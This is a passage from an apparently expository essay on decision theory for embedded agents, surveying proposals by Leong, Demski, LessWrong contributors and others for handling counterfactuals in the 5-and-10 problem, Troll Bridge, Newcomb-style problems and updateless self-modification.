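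In the 5-and-10 problem, we erase the information that the agent maximizes utility and keep only that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Every value of p is consistent with this description, and the average payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p. The best agent of this kind has p = 0 and takes the $10. This calculation requires neither exploration nor a false statement about a particular program.

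Leong's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. An agent that sees the million must be one that takes only the second box, so it seems to have no choice left. Leong erases both what the agent will do and the fact that the box is full. This leaves agents that take one box and get $1,000,000, and agents that take both and get $1,000.

Erasing too much can leave the result undefined. Suppose agents who take one box can then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while those who take both can choose between nothing and $10 million. If we forget everything about how the agent decides, agents who take one box no longer all get the same amount. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all the choices. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

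Leong's proposal remains informal. It replaces the agent's function f with a function f′ that gives a different output but shares certain "as of yet unstated similarities" with f. It then substitutes f′ into every process that depends on f. This step assumes it is already known which processes depend on f, but FDT left that dependence undefined.

Leong would answer that such dependence belongs to a reasoner's knowledge rather than to the world. Suppose two people each choose A or B, and a predictor knows that each will choose A if told either that the other will choose A or that the other will make the same choice. Someone told that the other will choose A can treat that choice as fixed, while someone told that the choices will match should treat the other's choice as changing with their own. If the two people hear different messages, one can regard the choices as linked while the other doesn't.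 This explains how reasonable people could draw different graphs, but an agent still needs a rule for deciding what to forget.

Troll Bridge shows why the rule matters. If the troll checks only whether PA is inconsistent, one can forget how the agent decides, remember that PA is consistent, and conclude that crossing yields 10. In the probabilistic version, the payoff depends on why the agent crosses, and Leong's method erases that information. Leong expects the method to work when the payoff depends only on the agent's actual or predicted outputs.

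### Conditionals that need not obey every proof

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski drew a different lesson from the bridge. On this view, an agent's counterfactual expectations should normally equal its conditional expectations, but the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other.

Demski argues that the two kinds of expectation should be equal because one can construct a Dutch book against any agent for whom they differ. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent will accept but that together guarantee a loss. The argument is weakest for actions the agent never takes, which are also the hardest cases, because bets on what follows from those actions never pay out. Still, it gives a reason not to choose counterfactuals arbitrarily.

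Demski's starting point is an approach that Eisenstat had favored. Probability theory doesn't tell people which beliefs are correct, only which combinations are coherent, and a theory of counterfactuals might do the same. Write C(A | B) for "A would be true if B were". The most permissive version of the theory has one basic axiom:

C(A | B) and B together imply A.

Under Demski's axiom, if the agent actually does B, its counterfactual about B has to match what happens. Interventions in ordinary causal models obey a similar condition, which *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) calls consistency. Setting a variable to its actual value leaves the other variables at their actual values. In a causal model, the remaining equations also determine what would happen if the variable were set to any other value, but Demski's axiom doesn't specify what would happen if the agent took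 an action it doesn't actually take.

This freedom blocks the proof about the bridge. An agent might have a counterfactual value of 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If PA proved that crossing yields −10, as the proof supposes, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual value could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked best, and the troll wouldn't punish it. So the step from "PA proves that crossing yields −10" to "crossing yields −10" fails, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without a proof that crossing yields −10, the conditional expectation can stay at 10 as well, so the two values differ only in a hypothetical case that never arises.

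A troll could instead punish agents whenever the two values differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide by conditional expectations, while agents who do decide that way don't cross. Nobody could then cross safely, so not crossing would no longer seem like a mistake.

The permissive theory does worse on simpler problems. In the 5-and-10 problem, the axiom corrects a false belief about the $10 only if the agent takes the $10. Demski doesn't want to force exploration, and hopes the agent will experiment when it thinks the information is worth the cost. An agent that is confident enough in its false belief may never experiment.

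Newcomb's problem shows that even experiments may not be enough. Suppose the small box contains $1, the other contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects one-boxing, and the agent plays many times. One hypothesis treats the prediction as fixed, and another treats it as changing with the choice:

| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fixed | 10 · P(one box) | 1 + 10 · P(one box) |
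| Prediction changes with the choice | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the agent mostly believes that the prediction is fixed, but it takes one box and gets $10. Both hypotheses can account for this. Given that the agent took one box, the hypothesis it favors implies that both boxes would have brought $11. The agent never sees what both boxes would have brought, so it can keep believing this indefinitely. A trader that bet both boxes would bring $1 probably loses its money. With ordinary conditional bets, the market would have refunded that trader.

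Demski therefore wanted a more restrictive theory, in which counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as the agent learns but need not always agree. One option is a new kind of bet on A given B. The market would refund it if B turned out false, as usual, but a proof of B → A wouldn't automatically make it a sure win. This approach means giving up the standard formula P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), even where P(B) is positive, and would probably still require a chicken rule. Demski thought such a theory had a good chance of solving the problem but had not constructed one. It wouldn't make the agent updateless, so counterfactual mugging would remain unsolved.

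### Changing the search or the agent

Two later proposals stay closer to the original proof search. In 2023, a LessWrong contributor independently rediscovered the chicken rule, as Nesov pointed out, and built it into a search that takes proofs in order of length. For each action, the agent looks for a proof of the utility that action yields. If it finds one, it records the utility and moves on to the next action. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes that action immediately.

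The standard argument for the chicken rule shows that, if PA is consistent, any proof that the agent won't take an action must be longer than the proof of the utility the agent records for that action. This protects the agent from the usual spurious proofs in the 5-and-10 problem. Slepnev's agent without proof limits works similarly but has a much larger safety margin.

With the new search, the agent doesn't cross Troll Bridge. If it crossed because of a proof that crossing yields 10, PA could prove that the agent gets 10, and so prove its own consistency.

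In another LessWrong proposal, the agent reasons about a substitute instead of itself. The world program takes an agent as its input. To evaluate a choice, the agent constructs a substitute program that makes this choice in the present situation and otherwise behaves as the agent does. It then looks for a proof of what the world program returns when given the substitute as input.

The contributor's motivating example is a professor who considers slashing their own car's tires. The professor is sensible and would do this only for a good reason, such as needing an excuse to miss an appointment. Imagining the act therefore suggests that such a reason exists, which makes the act look better than it is. Imagining the professor replaced by something that simply slashes the tires provides no such evidence.

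In the 5-and-10 problem, the substitutes are almost constant programs. Proving what they get only requires tracing a short computation, so the problem with Löb's theorem doesn't arise and the agent takes the $10. The substitute method also removes the agent's false certainty about the original Troll Bridge. PA can't prove that a substitute that crosses gets 10, because that would require proving PA consistent. It can't prove that the substitute gets −10 either, because that is false. An agent that acts only on proofs still has no reason to cross, but it no longer believes that the bridge would explode.

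Like the substitution method that a reader suggested to Slepnev in 2010, this one misses disguised copies of the agent. One reader therefore called it "basically CDT". Its inventor conceded that the agent would defect against some programs that cooperate only when their cooperation makes a difference. PrudentBot, for example, defects against a program that always cooperates. If the agent's substitutes are constant programs, PrudentBot defects against all of them, so the agent defects too.

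Logicians have also studied how to reason from counterfactual assumptions without a theory of possible worlds. *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski, 2025) defines proof systems in which each assumption has a mode that reflects its relation to the facts. Such a system might stop a proof from freely combining "suppose I take the $10" with "I will take the $5". But Więckowski didn't design these systems for agents, and one would still have to decide which facts about other programs to keep under a counterfactual assumption.

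### What updateless agents have to assume

Other recent work takes some conditional as given and asks what an agent could do with it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when an agent that could rewrite itself would have no reason to do so. They write π* for the agent's policy, which assigns an action to each observation. Their simplest updateless agent responds to an observation o with the action a that maximizes

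E(u | π*(o) = a).

This is an ordinary conditional expectation. To an outsider who knows the policy, the condition is either certain or impossible. Demski and colleagues avoid this by treating π* as the agent's own name for its policy, so that the condition means roughly "I do a". The agent can be uncertain whether this is true as long as it doesn't know the details of its policy. The theory therefore assumes that the agent doesn't know its own action and that its conditional expectations are sensible. Making them sensible was the difficulty in the 5-and-10 problem. If the agent also accepts the proofs it finds, this definition doesn't block the Troll Bridge argument.

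Even with good conditional expectations, an agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button, forgets which, learns that this is its second attempt, and chooses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability r, pressing red has an expected value of $5r and pressing green $10(1 − r), so it presses red whenever r is above two thirds. An agent that chose its whole policy at once would press green both times.

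Demski and colleagues prove that the agent that chooses a whole policy never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its expected utility depends only on its outward behavior. Any policy that involves self-modification behaves outwardly like some policy that doesn't, so it can't have higher expected utility. For the agent that chooses one action at a time, they need several further assumptions, including that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that the assumption is strong.

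They also return to Garrabrant's obstacle about facts that the agent has already learned. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so an agent shouldn't simply do what it would have committed to at the start. A variant of counterfactual mugging suggests an alternative. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. The coin's bias is unknown, but the agent sees some practice tosses first.

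If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use those tosses to estimate the coin's bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses it saw and pay. So an updateless agent should learn from evidence unless the predictor's reasoning gives the agent a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want the same behavior for facts that an agent learns by computing, but it isn't clear what counts as an observation in that case. They describe an unpublished modification of logical induction by Eisenstat that solves part of the problem, and conjecture that a few more coherence conditions would let their simplest agent use the modified version.

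*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) handles dependence more directly. In classical game theory, a player evaluates a change of strategy by assuming that the other players' strategies stay the same. This assumption is often wrong when the players run related programs, so the paper gives each agent a "dependency distribution", which assigns probabilities to various relations between the agents and their environment. With a suitable distribution, mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium. The paper shows clearly how to use knowledge of dependence, but it doesn't explain where the distribution comes from, so it gives no way to determine which other programs would change with the agent's output.

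### An intervention on logic

The most direct attempt to define FDT's intervention, by another LessWrong contributor, starts from the problem called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and takes you to town only if the driver predicts that you will pay on arrival. You are now in town and must decide whether to pay. In a graph of logical dependence, being in town is downstream of what your algorithm does, yet you have already observed that you are in town.

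This can't happen in an ordinary causal graph, where everything downstream of an action lies in the future. Pearl's method therefore doesn't specify whether an intervention should keep or forget what the agent has observed downstream. A logical intervention must specify this, and also whether to cut the arrows leading into the agent's algorithm:

| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
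|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Leave incoming arrows | Doesn't pay (evidential decision theory) | Pays |

The agent pays only if it forgets that it is in town, unless it has some separate way to honor commitments. The contributor was unsure whether it should also cut the incoming arrows.

Troll Bridge seems to give a reason to cut the arrows into the agent's choice. Suppose the graph has an arrow from the consistency of PA to that choice, as Eisenstat's diagnosis suggests. If the agent leaves the arrow in place, supposing that it crosses may still count as evidence that PA is inconsistent. Cutting the arrow removes that evidence, so the agent can cross if it thinks an inconsistency is unlikely. In the 5-and-10 problem, the only arrow that matters runs from the choice to the payoff, so the agent takes the $10.

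All of this depends on having the right graph. The contributor proposes to find it as statisticians often find causal graphs, by checking which facts are independent once others are known. But a fact the agent already knows has probability 1 and is trivially independent of everything. The agent would have to forget it first, perhaps by resetting a logical inductor to an earlier day. Another suggestion, which would work even for known facts, is to count two facts as related if an argument for one makes it easier to argue for the other. Neither method exists in a form that a program could use, and the contributor's best version of the procedure still has a person draw the graph by intuition.
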